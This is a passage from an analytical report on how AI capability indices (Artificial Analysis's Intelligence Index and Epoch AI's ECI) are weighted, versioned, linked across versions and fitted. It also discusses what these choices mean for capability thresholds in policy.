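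Weights can also change which model is in first place. When version 5.0 came out in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Opus 5.5 scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 61% on CritPt, while Astra scored 63% and 72%. Within Science the two tests count 60% and 40%, so the category scores are:

Opus 5.5: 0.6 × 59 + 0.4 × 61 = 59.8

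Astra: 0.6 × 63 + 0.4 × 72 = 66.6

Calculated from the totals, the other three categories average about 57.4 for Opus 5.5 and 53.8 for Astra. If Science counted for half of the index, Astra would lead by 60.2 to 58.6. The two would tie if Science counted for roughly 35%. These figures are approximate because the published totals are rounded and because Astra's CritPt score comes from its high effort setting while its total comes from its max setting. But with Science at half of the index, Astra would still lead if its CritPt score were 65%.

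A regulator concerned about AI speeding up dangerous research could easily defend giving Science half the weight, while someone choosing a model for office work could just as easily give it very little.

### The judgements behind the weights

Artificial Analysis publishes separate indices for different professions, which reuse most of the same tests but weight them differently. AutomationBench-AA makes up 5% of the main index but 35% of the strategy and operations index. Avoiding invented answers counts for 5% of the main index and 15% of the index for legal work, where a made-up court case could do real harm. The finance index has no coding tests. The equal split in the main index is therefore a decision about what general-purpose AI is for, and a rule based on the index would depend on that decision.

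A test's actual influence also differs from its stated weight because it depends on how far apart the models' scores are. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each have a weight of 15%. On FrontierCode, Opus 5.5 scored 46% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 28%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, they scored 59% and 13%. FrontierCode therefore accounts for 2.7 points of the 26-point gap between their index values, and Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for 6.9.

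The choice of questions also affects the spread. The CritPt score in the index excludes 30 of the benchmark's 70 problems because seven frontier models had solved them in every attempt. Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 11 percentage points on the remaining 40. If both models can solve all 30 excluded problems, the lead on the full set would be about 6 points.

Within Coding, the weights of 15% for FrontierCode and 10% for Terminal-Bench 4.0 reflect a view of what good programming is. Terminal-Bench 4.0 measures whether the result passes every automatic test, while FrontierCode also measures whether the software's maintainers would accept the change. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest Terminal-Bench 4.0 score of any model, at 67%. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reported that it scored only 25.5% on FrontierCode. Its Coding score is therefore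 about 42. Swapping the two weights would raise that to about 50 and add two points to its index value of 46.

The index rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know something. AA-Omniscience has one component for the share of correct answers and another for avoiding false ones. This discourages guessing, which carries no penalty on a test that counts only correct answers. A model that declined all 3,000 questions would earn the full 5 points for not inventing answers but none of the 10 points for accuracy, so a capable model would not benefit from this strategy.

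The tests are in English and mostly consist of text, and Artificial Analysis reports multilingual ability, speech and visual reasoning separately. However, 272 of the 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions include an image. A model that can't accept images receives only the text of those questions but is still graded on them, which can lower its index score by up to 2.7 points.

### AI models as judges

The weights of the tests graded by other AI models add up to 60% of the index, although one of these tests, FrontierCode, also uses ordinary software tests. Programs check the results for the remaining 40%.

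A judge model might favour work that resembles its own. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis therefore uses panels of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and picks one judge from the panel for each comparison or requirement. It also accounts for the judges' reliability when fitting the ratings. These steps should reduce favouritism towards any one company's models, but they can't remove a preference that all three judges share, such as for long or polished reports.

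A single OpenAI model grades each of the other four tests, which together make up 45% of the index. The risk is smaller for AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond because the grader mainly compares an answer with a known correct one. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed several of its graders and updated one of the tests in August 2026, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. This offers some reassurance about the order of the models, but less about the use of a threshold, since a small rise in all scores could push a model over it.

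### Hand-set and fitted weights compared

The main advantage of the AA index over the ECI is that one organisation runs all the tests under common conditions. For Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, every model uses the same harness, has a limit of 1,000 steps and attempts each task three times.

Scores from other sources can differ considerably from those Artificial Analysis measures. Anthropic's launch figures for Fable 5.2, reproduced in Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*, list Terminal-Bench-Science scores of 58.7% for Opus 5.5 and 68.1% for Astra. Artificial Analysis had measured 59% and 63%, respectively. The Opus 5.5 scores nearly match, but Astra's lead is more than twice as large in the launch figures. Using 68.1% would raise Astra's index value by about 0.8 points, which is most of the gap between it and Opus 5.5. Such differences can affect the ECI because many of its scores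 come from outside sources.

Even under common test conditions, a model can have several scores, because many models let the user choose how much effort to spend on a task and Artificial Analysis scores each setting separately. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at max effort, where it costs ten times as much per task. A rule based on the index would have to specify the effort setting as well as the model.

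Running everything in-house is also expensive. Fable 5.2 produced 275 million tokens (word fragments) during its evaluation. At the list price of $40 per million, this output alone would cost $11,000. Coverage also falls when the tests change. Six days after version 5.0 came out, Raschka found totals for only 15 of the 87 models in his gallery that had a page on the company's site. Missing scores are much less of a problem for the ECI, which needs only some of the benchmark scores for each model.

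A gain of ten percentage points on HLE-Diamond always adds one point to a model's AA index, whereas a test has little influence on the ECI values of models that score near its maximum.

This makes the fit better at extracting information about general capability, but the fit doesn't account for how important each test is. If scores on an honesty test had little to do with how capable models were in other respects, the fit would give the test a shallow slope or a high noise level, and the test would hardly affect the ECI. Artificial Analysis can give such a test a weight of 5% or 15% because it thinks honesty matters. This is an advantage of hand-set weights for policy, since a dangerous ability may not rise in step with other abilities. The disadvantage is that whoever sets the weights has to justify them.

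Fitting the weights doesn't remove human choice either, because somebody still selects the benchmarks. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a separate fitted index from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast the quality-adjusted price of AI falls. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination (models may have seen their questions in training) barely changed the ranking of the models, with an agreement of 0.998 out of 1. But the distances between the models changed enough to alter the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, against a main estimate of 0.73 (a fall of about 52% a year). A threshold is a position on the scale, so changes in those distances can move models across it even if the ranking stays the same.

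## What happens when tests saturate and new ones come in

When a benchmark saturates, Epoch AI keeps it in its table, adds harder ones and refits everything, so old scores drift slightly with each refit. Artificial Analysis replaces the saturated benchmark with a harder one and gives the index a new version number, so old scores mostly stay the same between versions and jump when a new one comes out.

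### One benchmark from launch to saturation

ARC-AGI came out in 2019, and its usefulness to the ECI has changed a great deal since. What a single score reveals about a model's capability depends on how steeply the expected score μ rises at that point and on how noisy the scores are there. The steepness of the curve is αμ(1 − μ), and in Epoch's Bayesian fit the noise is 2*n*√(μ(1 − μ)). Statisticians measure information by squaring the ratio of the two, which gives approximately

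information = α²μ(1 − μ) / 4*n*²

This is highest at an expected score of 50% and approaches zero at both ends of the scale. With ARC-AGI's published difficulty (145.4) and slope (0.21), it works out as follows:

| Model | ECI | Expected ARC-AGI score | Information, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 2% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 4% | 15% |
| o1 | 142.7 | 36% | 92% |
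| GPT-5 | 150 | 72% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 86% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 99% | 5% |

When GPT-4 was current, ARC-AGI was nearly useless for ranking models because they all scored close to zero. It was most useful from late 2024 to late 2025, when new models scored between about 33% and 86%, but it is nearly useless again for ranking GPT-6 Astra.

A second problem with a new benchmark is that nobody knows how hard it is. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most scores therefore lie on the flat bottom of the curve.

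A made-up example shows why the error tends to go in that direction. Suppose a new benchmark has a true difficulty of 168.5 and the same slope as ARC-AGI, and the best models, at an ECI of 150, score 2% on it. If the estimated difficulty were 10 points too low, the equation would predict a score of 14%, an error of 12 percentage points. If it were 10 points too high, the prediction would be 0.3%, an error of less than 2 percentage points. Least squares penalises the square of the error, so the penalty for the low estimate is about 50 times the penalty for the high one. The low score is therefore strong evidence that the benchmark isn't easy, but only weak evidence against it being very hard.

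Epoch's Bayesian fit should remove much of this bias because it assumes less noise near zero. At a noise level of 0.10, both wrong guesses in the example are about 1.8 standard deviations from the actual score. But the slope of a new benchmark is also unknown. A score of 2% at an ECI of 150 fits a difficulty of 163 if the slope is 0.31 and 189 if it is 0.1. Determining which is right requires scores from stronger models.

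Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty also inflates the capability estimates of models tested on it. If the difficulty is 10 points too high, a score of 10% implies a capability that is also 10 points too high. Results on other benchmarks reduce the error, but the first model to make progress on a new test may still get an ECI that is later revised down.

A saturated benchmark is still worth keeping. ARC-AGI provides little information about GPT-6 Astra, but it remains one of the better measurements of o1 and GPT-5. It is also part of the chain of shared tests that connects old models to new ones.

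Old benchmarks can do some harm, however, if their answer keys contain mistakes. Ho and colleagues note that such errors cap the achievable score. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, so a perfect model scores 95%. If the benchmark has ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, a score of 95% corresponds to an ECI of about 159. A model with an ECI of 166 should have scored 99%, so the missing four points pull its estimated ECI down.

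### No maximum, but less precision at the top

An index can have no upper limit and still measure the best models badly. Imagine a model that has taken ten benchmarks, five with WeirdML's difficulty and slope and five with ARC-AGI's. If the noise level is 0.10 throughout and the difficulties and slopes are known exactly, adding up the information from all ten gives these typical errors (one standard deviation):

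| The model's true ECI | Typical error in ECI points |
|---|---|
| 150 | 0.9 |
| 166 | 2.4 |
| 180 | 4.5 |

The index can still give a score of 180, but the error is five times as large as at 150. At 150, most of the information comes from the steep ARC-AGI-like tests. By 166, those tests are nearly saturated, and the shallow WeirdML-like tests provide 60% of the remaining information.

A single new benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI but with a difficulty of 166 would give more information about a model at 166 than the ten old ones together, and would cut the error from 2.4 points to 1.5. Anthropic has had too few such tests for the index it keeps for its own models.

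That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the new test's difficulty is known. Only the strongest models score well above zero on a very hard test, so its difficulty has to be estimated from those same models. Their scores show clearly which of them is ahead and by how much, but much less about how far the whole group is above GPT-5, because that estimate depends on older tests that the group has nearly saturated. This is acceptable for ranking the models, but applying a threshold at a fixed ECI value also requires knowing their distance from GPT-5.

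The uncertainty can also be lopsided for the highest-scoring models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gave Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model of November 2025, an ECI of 153.99 with a range from 151.54 to 158.38, which extends 2.5 points down and 4.4 points up. Near-perfect scores on easy tests would produce this pattern, because they are good evidence that a model isn't weak but poor evidence of how strong it is.

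What little a near-perfect score shows about a model's capability depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a version in which the expected score rises in a straight line until it reaches 100% and then stays there. It fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4%. On the logistic curve, a model expected to score 99% on a test like ARC-AGI is about 8 points ahead of one expected to score 95%. On the straight-line version, any model past the point where the line reaches 100% has the same expected score, so the test can't show how far past it is. The data don't clearly favour either shape, so an ECI based mainly on nearly saturated tests depends partly on which formula is chosen.

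### Why the scores of unchanged models move

Epoch AI estimates all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, so every new result can affect every model's score. It warns that scores may shift slightly even for models whose own data haven't changed.

o1, for example, should score about 36% on ARC-AGI. If results from newer models show that ARC-AGI is one point harder than Epoch had estimated, o1's score on it implies a capability one point higher than before. If o1 has four equally informative scores and the difficulty estimates for the other three benchmarks don't change, its ECI rises by a quarter of a point, even though nobody has run o1 again.

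The observed shifts are about that size. The score for o1 went from 142.3 in Epoch AI's earlier table to 142.67 in a later one, and GPT-5.5 Pro went from 161.3 in one table to 161.7 in another. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a shift of 0.4 equals about ten days of progress. It is also small compared with the uncertainty, since the later table gives o1 a range from 140.92 to 143.72. A shift of this size would matter only for a model very close to a threshold, and the index isn't precise enough to show reliably which side of the threshold such a model is on.

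Larger revisions are possible. Claude Opus 4's score rose 2.3 points between the 2025 paper and September 2026, equivalent to about two months of progress, although the reasoning setting may explain part of the rise.

Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 cancels out any even stretching or shrinking of the whole scale. In one robustness check, Ho and colleagues added about 100 older benchmark results left out of their main analysis. The distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 shrank by 6%, from 1.05 raw units to 0.99, but in both fits o1 was 65% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and o3 was 87%. Because the whole scale had shrunk evenly, hardly any model would have moved on an anchored scale.

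A model's ECI can change when Epoch revises its estimate of an anchor model, even though the anchors' own scores stay fixed. Suppose new results show that GPT-5 is stronger than Epoch thought, so that the gap between it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 5% wider. Epoch still defines that gap as 20 points, so every point becomes 5% bigger. A model that was 37 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now 37/1.05, or 35.2, points above it. Its ECI falls from 167 to about 165, although the model hasn't changed.

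The result is a little different if the gap widens because Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns out to be weaker. GPT-5 and the newer models then keep their distances from each other in raw units, and only the size of a point changes:

| ECI before | After, if GPT-5 is stronger | After, if Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 139.5 | 140.5 |
| 167 | 165.2 | 166.2 |
| 200 | 196.7 | 197.6 |

A 5% error is quite possible, because it is only one ECI point between the two anchors, which is small compared with the published uncertainty ranges. The same error will have a larger effect on the newest models' scores as models improve. Moving the upper anchor to a newer model would fix this but would also renumber the index.

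### The AA index from 2024 to version 5.0.1

Artificial Analysis started its index in January 2024. The version history that Artificial Analysis publishes gives only dates for versions 1.0 to 1.3, which lasted until February 2025, and for version 2.0, which lasted until August. After that it lists the changes:

| Version | Start | Tests removed | Tests added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | August 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | AIME 2025, IFBench (following instructions) |
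| 2.2 | August 2025 | none | AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | none | Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks), τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice), LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles), AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA (professional work), AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking (customer service) |
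| 4.2 | September 2026 | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, a hard subset of CritPt v2 |

The index's set of tests changed eight times in 15 months, or about once every two months. Versions 4.1.1, 4.3.1, 4.3.2 and 5.0.1 changed only how Artificial Analysis ran, graded or scaled existing tests. Counting those, the index went through nine versions in 2026, four of them in September.

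By version 5.0, the index had dropped six of the ten tests in version 4.0 and replaced the other four with newer editions.

Artificial Analysis removed several tests because they had saturated. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, it and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 90% on MMLU-Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). Version 4.0 of the index dropped the test less than two months later. IFBench and GPQA Diamond were removed for the same reason. Artificial Analysis also wanted tasks closer to paid work and questions that developers couldn't have trained on. Private test material made up 20% of the index in version 4.1, 40% in version 4.2 and 60% in version 5.0.

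When it announced version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that it had held back updates to keep the index stable for users during several big model launches. It then decided that the frontier was moving too fast to wait for version 5 and brought some of the planned changes forward.

Each new set of harder tests pushed scores down. Gemini 3 Pro had led version 3.0 with 73. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* reported that the best score on version 4.0 was 50, by GPT-5.2. The top score rose to 61 by the end of May 2026, was 60 when version 4.1 launched in June, rose to 63 in August, fell to 58 when version 5.0 launched, and reached 65 in November. On raw scores, the best model of November 2026 looks worse than the best model of November 2025. A threshold of 70, set in late 2025 without specifying a version, would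 have covered Gemini 3 Pro at its release but none of the much stronger models that led the index over the following year.

Version 4.0 also changed the order of the models. On version 3.0, Artificial Analysis scored Gemini 3 Pro at 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 70. On version 4.0, The Decoder listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 49 and Gemini 3 Pro at 48. According to VentureBeat, Artificial Analysis puts the index's 95% confidence interval at less than ±1%, but a one-point difference between two rounded scores is still hard to distinguish from a tie. The change in the gap between the models is clearer, because Gemini 3 Pro lost 25 points while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 21.

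### Changes within a version

A model's score can change even within a named version of the index. GPT-5.2 had 50 points when version 4.0 came out. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* later listed it at 51, with the index still at version 4.0. In the meantime, Artificial Analysis had updated the GDPval-AA ratings used in the index and replaced the AI models that graded two of the tests. Artificial Analysis doesn't say which of these changes, if any, raised GPT-5.2's score.

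The company replaced those graders, both Google models, because Google was phasing them out. An index that relies on AI judges may therefore have to change even if its owner doesn't want it to.

The August 2026 change of graders, version 4.1.1, moved most models' scores by less than a point, but Artificial Analysis reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. In version 4.2, the company gave SciCode programs 300 seconds to finish instead of 60, because the old limit had failed some programs that were slow but correct. Corrections like these make the index more accurate, but they also mean that a model can cross a threshold because its scoring changed.

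### Linking version 4.0 to version 4.1

When a measure changes, the obvious remedy is linking, which means using models scored on both versions to convert scores from one to the other. The move from version 4.0 to 4.1 in June 2026 is a good test case because some models have scores on both versions.

Subtracting a fixed number of points does not convert version 4.0 scores to version 4.1 scores, because some models fell much further than others. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost five points, going from 61 to 56 and from 60 to 55, but other models lost far more. The table compares a copy of the version 4.0 scores in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), made nine days before the change, with the version 4.1 scores published by Artificial Analysis (2026). The old score for Kimi K2.6 comes from another copy, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026).

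| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change | Version 4.1 score predicted by linear linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | −11.2 | 49 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −10.7 | 45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 | 44 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −11.8 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 | 40 |

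The last column uses linear linking, a standard method that matches the average and the spread of the two sets of scores. The seven models average 56.1 on version 4.0 and 47.1 on version 4.1, and their scores are 1.61 times as spread out on the new version. The conversion is therefore

version 4.1 score = 47.1 + 1.61 × (version 4.0 score − 56.1)

For five of the seven models, the prediction is within about a point of the real score, which is good enough for many purposes. It is 3 points too high for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4 points too low for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

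A more elaborate formula wouldn't solve the problem with DeepSeek. On version 4.0, MiMo-V2.5-Pro was ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 53.8 to 51.5. On version 4.1 it was behind by 42 to 44. Suppose a rule had applied to models scoring at least 53 on version 4.0. It would have covered MiMo and left out DeepSeek, and no threshold on version 4.1 can do that, because any value low enough to include MiMo also includes DeepSeek. Every sensible conversion turns a higher old score into a higher new score, so it can stretch or squeeze the scale but can't change the order of the models. (MEO Advisors' copy doesn't give effort settings, and a difference in settings could account for part of DeepSeek's change.)

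Linking is also least reliable for the scores that policies are most likely to use as thresholds. A threshold for future models will usually be higher than the score of every model that exists when someone sets it, so no model scored on both versions will be near it. For example, the linear formula would convert a threshold of 70 on version 4.0 to 69.5 on version 4.1. Subtracting about 5.3 points, a simpler rule that fits the two best models very well, would convert it to 64.7. Both methods are reasonable, but their results differ by almost five points.

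The later move from version 4.3 to 5.0 shifted scores even more unevenly. Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download, or soon will be able to) grew from 3 points to 12. The gap between the lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so no single scaling factor fits both models.

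杨 attributes the wider open-weight gap to the switch to private questions, which removed points that some models had gained from public ones. That may be part of the reason, but the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private. Terminal-Bench-Science is also very hard, and most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested scored under 10% on it. Because the company changed the tests' privacy, difficulty and subject matter at once, we can't tell from the totals how much each change contributed.

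### How exam boards link tests

Exam boards have dealt with the same problem for decades. They need new questions for every sitting, because candidates pass old ones on, and some papers turn out harder than others. A common solution is to include some of the same questions in both years' papers. If this year's candidates do better than last year's on the shared questions, they are probably stronger. If they do equally well on those but worse on the rest, the new paper is probably harder, and the board adjusts the marks. Kolen and Brennan's textbook *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking* (2014) describes this method and many variations.

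Psychometricians use the word "equating" only for conversions that make two sets of scores interchangeable. Dorans and Holland (2000) list five requirements in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*. The two tests must measure the same thing, and they must be equally reliable. Converting a score and then converting it back must return the original score. It must make no difference to candidates which test they take. Finally, the conversion must be the same whichever group of candidates it is based on.

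Version 4.1 fails at least two of these. Artificial Analysis described it as a shift towards agentic workloads, in which a model works through many steps with tools, so the two versions measure somewhat different things. The conversion also depends on which models are used to calculate it. It subtracts about 5 points when based on the best Anthropic and OpenAI models, but about 11 when based on MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

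When two tests can't be equated, exam boards can publish a table of roughly corresponding scores, called a concordance. The College Board did this after it redesigned the SAT, an American university entrance exam, in 2016. A concordance is useful for comparing groups of candidates, but any one person might not have got the matching score on the other test. A regulator with a threshold on the AA index has to decide about individual models, which is the use a concordance supports least well.

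A tester can run the same AI model on the old and new versions of a test under the same conditions, which isn't possible with students because they learn something from the first exam. Artificial Analysis could make every conversion between old and new scores more reliable by running a broad group of models on both versions in the same week and publishing both totals. This works only while the models are available, and Claude Fable 5, the top scorer on version 4.1, was not available for use when that version came out.

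### How statisticians chain price indices

A consumer price index has a similar weakness. It tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods, but people stop buying some goods and start buying others, so the basket goes out of date. The *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2020), published by the International Monetary Fund and other international bodies, describes how to chain the old basket to the new one. Statisticians price both baskets in the same period, then use the new basket to measure percentage changes from that point on, so a difference in total price between the baskets doesn't affect the index. If the index stands at 120 when the basket changes, and the new basket costs 3% more a year later, the index rises to 120 × 1.03 = 123.6.

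Chaining the AA index would remove the misleading drop from 73 to 50, but the result depends on which models link the old and new versions. Claude Opus 4.8 kept 91% of its score in the move to version 4.1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80%. To continue from the old level, a chain has to scale later scores up by about 10% if it links through Claude Opus 4.8 and by about 24% if it links through Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every later value is therefore about 13% higher in the chain through Gemini. Averaging over many models helps, but as the DeepSeek example shows, it doesn't make the individual conversions right.

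Errors also build up with each link. The tests changed five times between version 3.0 and version 5.0. If each link had an independent error of 2 points, the error over the whole chain would be about 4.5 points.

Price indices have a related problem called chain drift. Shoppers stock up when an item is on sale and buy little of it just after the price goes back up. If the index updates its weights often, it can give the fall more weight than the rise and end up below its starting point even though every price has returned to its old level. Frequent updates keep the basket of goods relevant but make drift more likely. An AI index could drift for similar reasons if its owner picks new tests based on the latest models' results.

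A more fundamental difference is that a price index mostly needs to measure changes correctly, whereas a capability threshold needs the level itself to keep its meaning. A price index can stand at 123.6 or 1,236, as long as it rises by 3% when prices do. But a value on a chained capability index gradually stops matching any description of what a model at that level can do.

Alongside version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. 杨 reports that the Progress Index covers the main language models released since November 2022 and that its design draws on the ECI. The Intelligence Index remains the company's main measure of the current frontier, and its tests will keep changing. The Progress Index is the better starting point for a rule that has to last several years. But if it fits all its data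 together, as the ECI does, its old values will also shift whenever new results come in.

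## What a single number leaves out

Even an index whose old values never changed would describe each AI model with one number. Artificial Analysis sets its index's weights by hand, so the AA index needs no theory of how abilities relate to each other. The ECI does need one, because it estimates a single capability for each model and uses it to explain the model's scores on every benchmark, from mathematics to programming to understanding video.

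Ho and colleagues admit that one number can't really capture what a model can do. They assumed that it could because few people had tried to combine benchmarks this way, and they wanted to see whether the simplest assumption would give informative results.

### How well one number fits

To check the assumption, Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with the scores the equation predicts from its capability. They measured the match with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

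R² can be converted into a typical error:

typical error = spread of the scores × √(1 − R²)

If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an R² of 0.81 leaves a typical error of about 9 points, and 0.71 leaves about 11. That is a good result for one number per model. But the equation was fitted to these same scores, so its errors on new scores would probably be larger.

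Rankings also support the assumption. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A mathematics test therefore agrees with a coding test nearly as well as with another mathematics test. The ECI's correlation with individual benchmarks had a median of 0.90 and ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, although some of that agreement is automatic because the ECI is calculated from those benchmarks.

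Epoch AI warns that some of these correlations come from comparing very old models with very new ones. Its data on time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank the second above the first.

Suppose a model's level on each test is its general capability plus a separate strength or weakness on that test, with a standard deviation of 4 ECI points. If general capability has a standard deviation of 12 points across a group of models, the correlation between two tests is 12²/(12² + 4²) = 0.90. If it has a standard deviation of only 3 points among frontier models, the correlation there is 3²/(3² + 4²) = 0.36. The test-specific strengths and weaknesses are just as large, but they matter much more when models are close in general capability. Policy thresholds are usually used to sort models at the frontier,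 so high correlations across many years of models are less reassuring than they seem.

### "Claudiness"

Some of the remaining errors are systematic. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies train their models for different strengths.

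In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for such patterns across the whole dataset. He used principal components analysis, which summarises a large table with a few weighted sums of its columns. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Each later component captures as much as possible of the variation that remains.

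Burnham started from the data behind the ECI. He kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and took each model's best result across its reasoning settings. The method needs a complete table, so he filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and similar in size, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. A model that scores highly on this component therefore tends to do well on nearly all the benchmarks, and this general ability is what the ECI is meant to measure.

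The second component had weights of both signs:

| Benchmark | What it involves | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Acting as an agent | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Acting as an agent | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual physics puzzles | −0.28 |
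| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A high value means a model is better at working as an agent than its general capability would suggest, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham called the component "Claudiness".

He does not say what percentage of the variation Claudiness accounts for. To judge whether Claudiness was real, he compared the size of each component with what random data of the same shape would produce. The first component was far larger than that, Claudiness was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The filled-in scores are another reason for caution. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, using their scores to fill its gaps makes the family look more distinctive than the real results alone would.

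Still, the pattern has some independent support. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found the same strength in software and weakness in mathematics across most generations of Claude. The weakness may be fading, since the mathematics results of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one ECI point of their general level.

### One ability or many

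Burnham offers two possible explanations for why one component dominates. In what he calls the "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability that helps with every task, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

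The difference matters for a threshold. In the deep world, a model could hardly become dangerous in one field without a high general score. In the contingent world, whether danger and general score rise together depends on what developers choose to work on, and a developer that put most of its effort into training a model to hack could make it dangerous without a high general score.

Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though he notes that training on such data might also improve a model's other abilities. One test would be to give models an unusual task they had not trained on and see whether the results followed general capability, but outsiders don't know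 what the models have trained on.

### Separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

Epoch also publishes versions of the ECI for particular fields. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics and software versions keep the general index's estimates of each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch then uses the older least-squares method to re-estimate every model's capability from its scores in that field alone, and rescales the results to the general index's two anchor models.

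A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. A model needs only two benchmark scores in a field to get an ECI for that field, so many field-specific ECIs are less certain than the general ones.

The mathematics and software versions can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software over the long run, partly because both have the same anchors. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is fixed at 20 points in each version, however much models improved in that field.

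The benchmark slopes remove differences between fields too. Suppose that the general ECI of the best models rises by 10 points, and that over the same period their scores go from 20% to 80% on a mathematics benchmark but only from 20% to 50% on a software benchmark. The log-odds rise by 2.77 and 1.39, so the general fit gives the benchmarks slopes of about 0.28 and 0.14. The field versions use those slopes to turn scores back into capability:

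Mathematics: 2.77 / 0.28 ≈ 10 points

Software: 1.39 / 0.14 ≈ 10 points

The steeper rise in mathematics scores could mean that models improved faster there, or that the questions in that benchmark were closer together in difficulty. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and the method in effect assumes the second, so both fields appear to have advanced equally.

By contrast, a model that suddenly jumps ahead in a single field stands out from the rest, because many models determine a benchmark's slope and one model has little effect on it. The field versions can also show a family of models moving from below its general level to above it.

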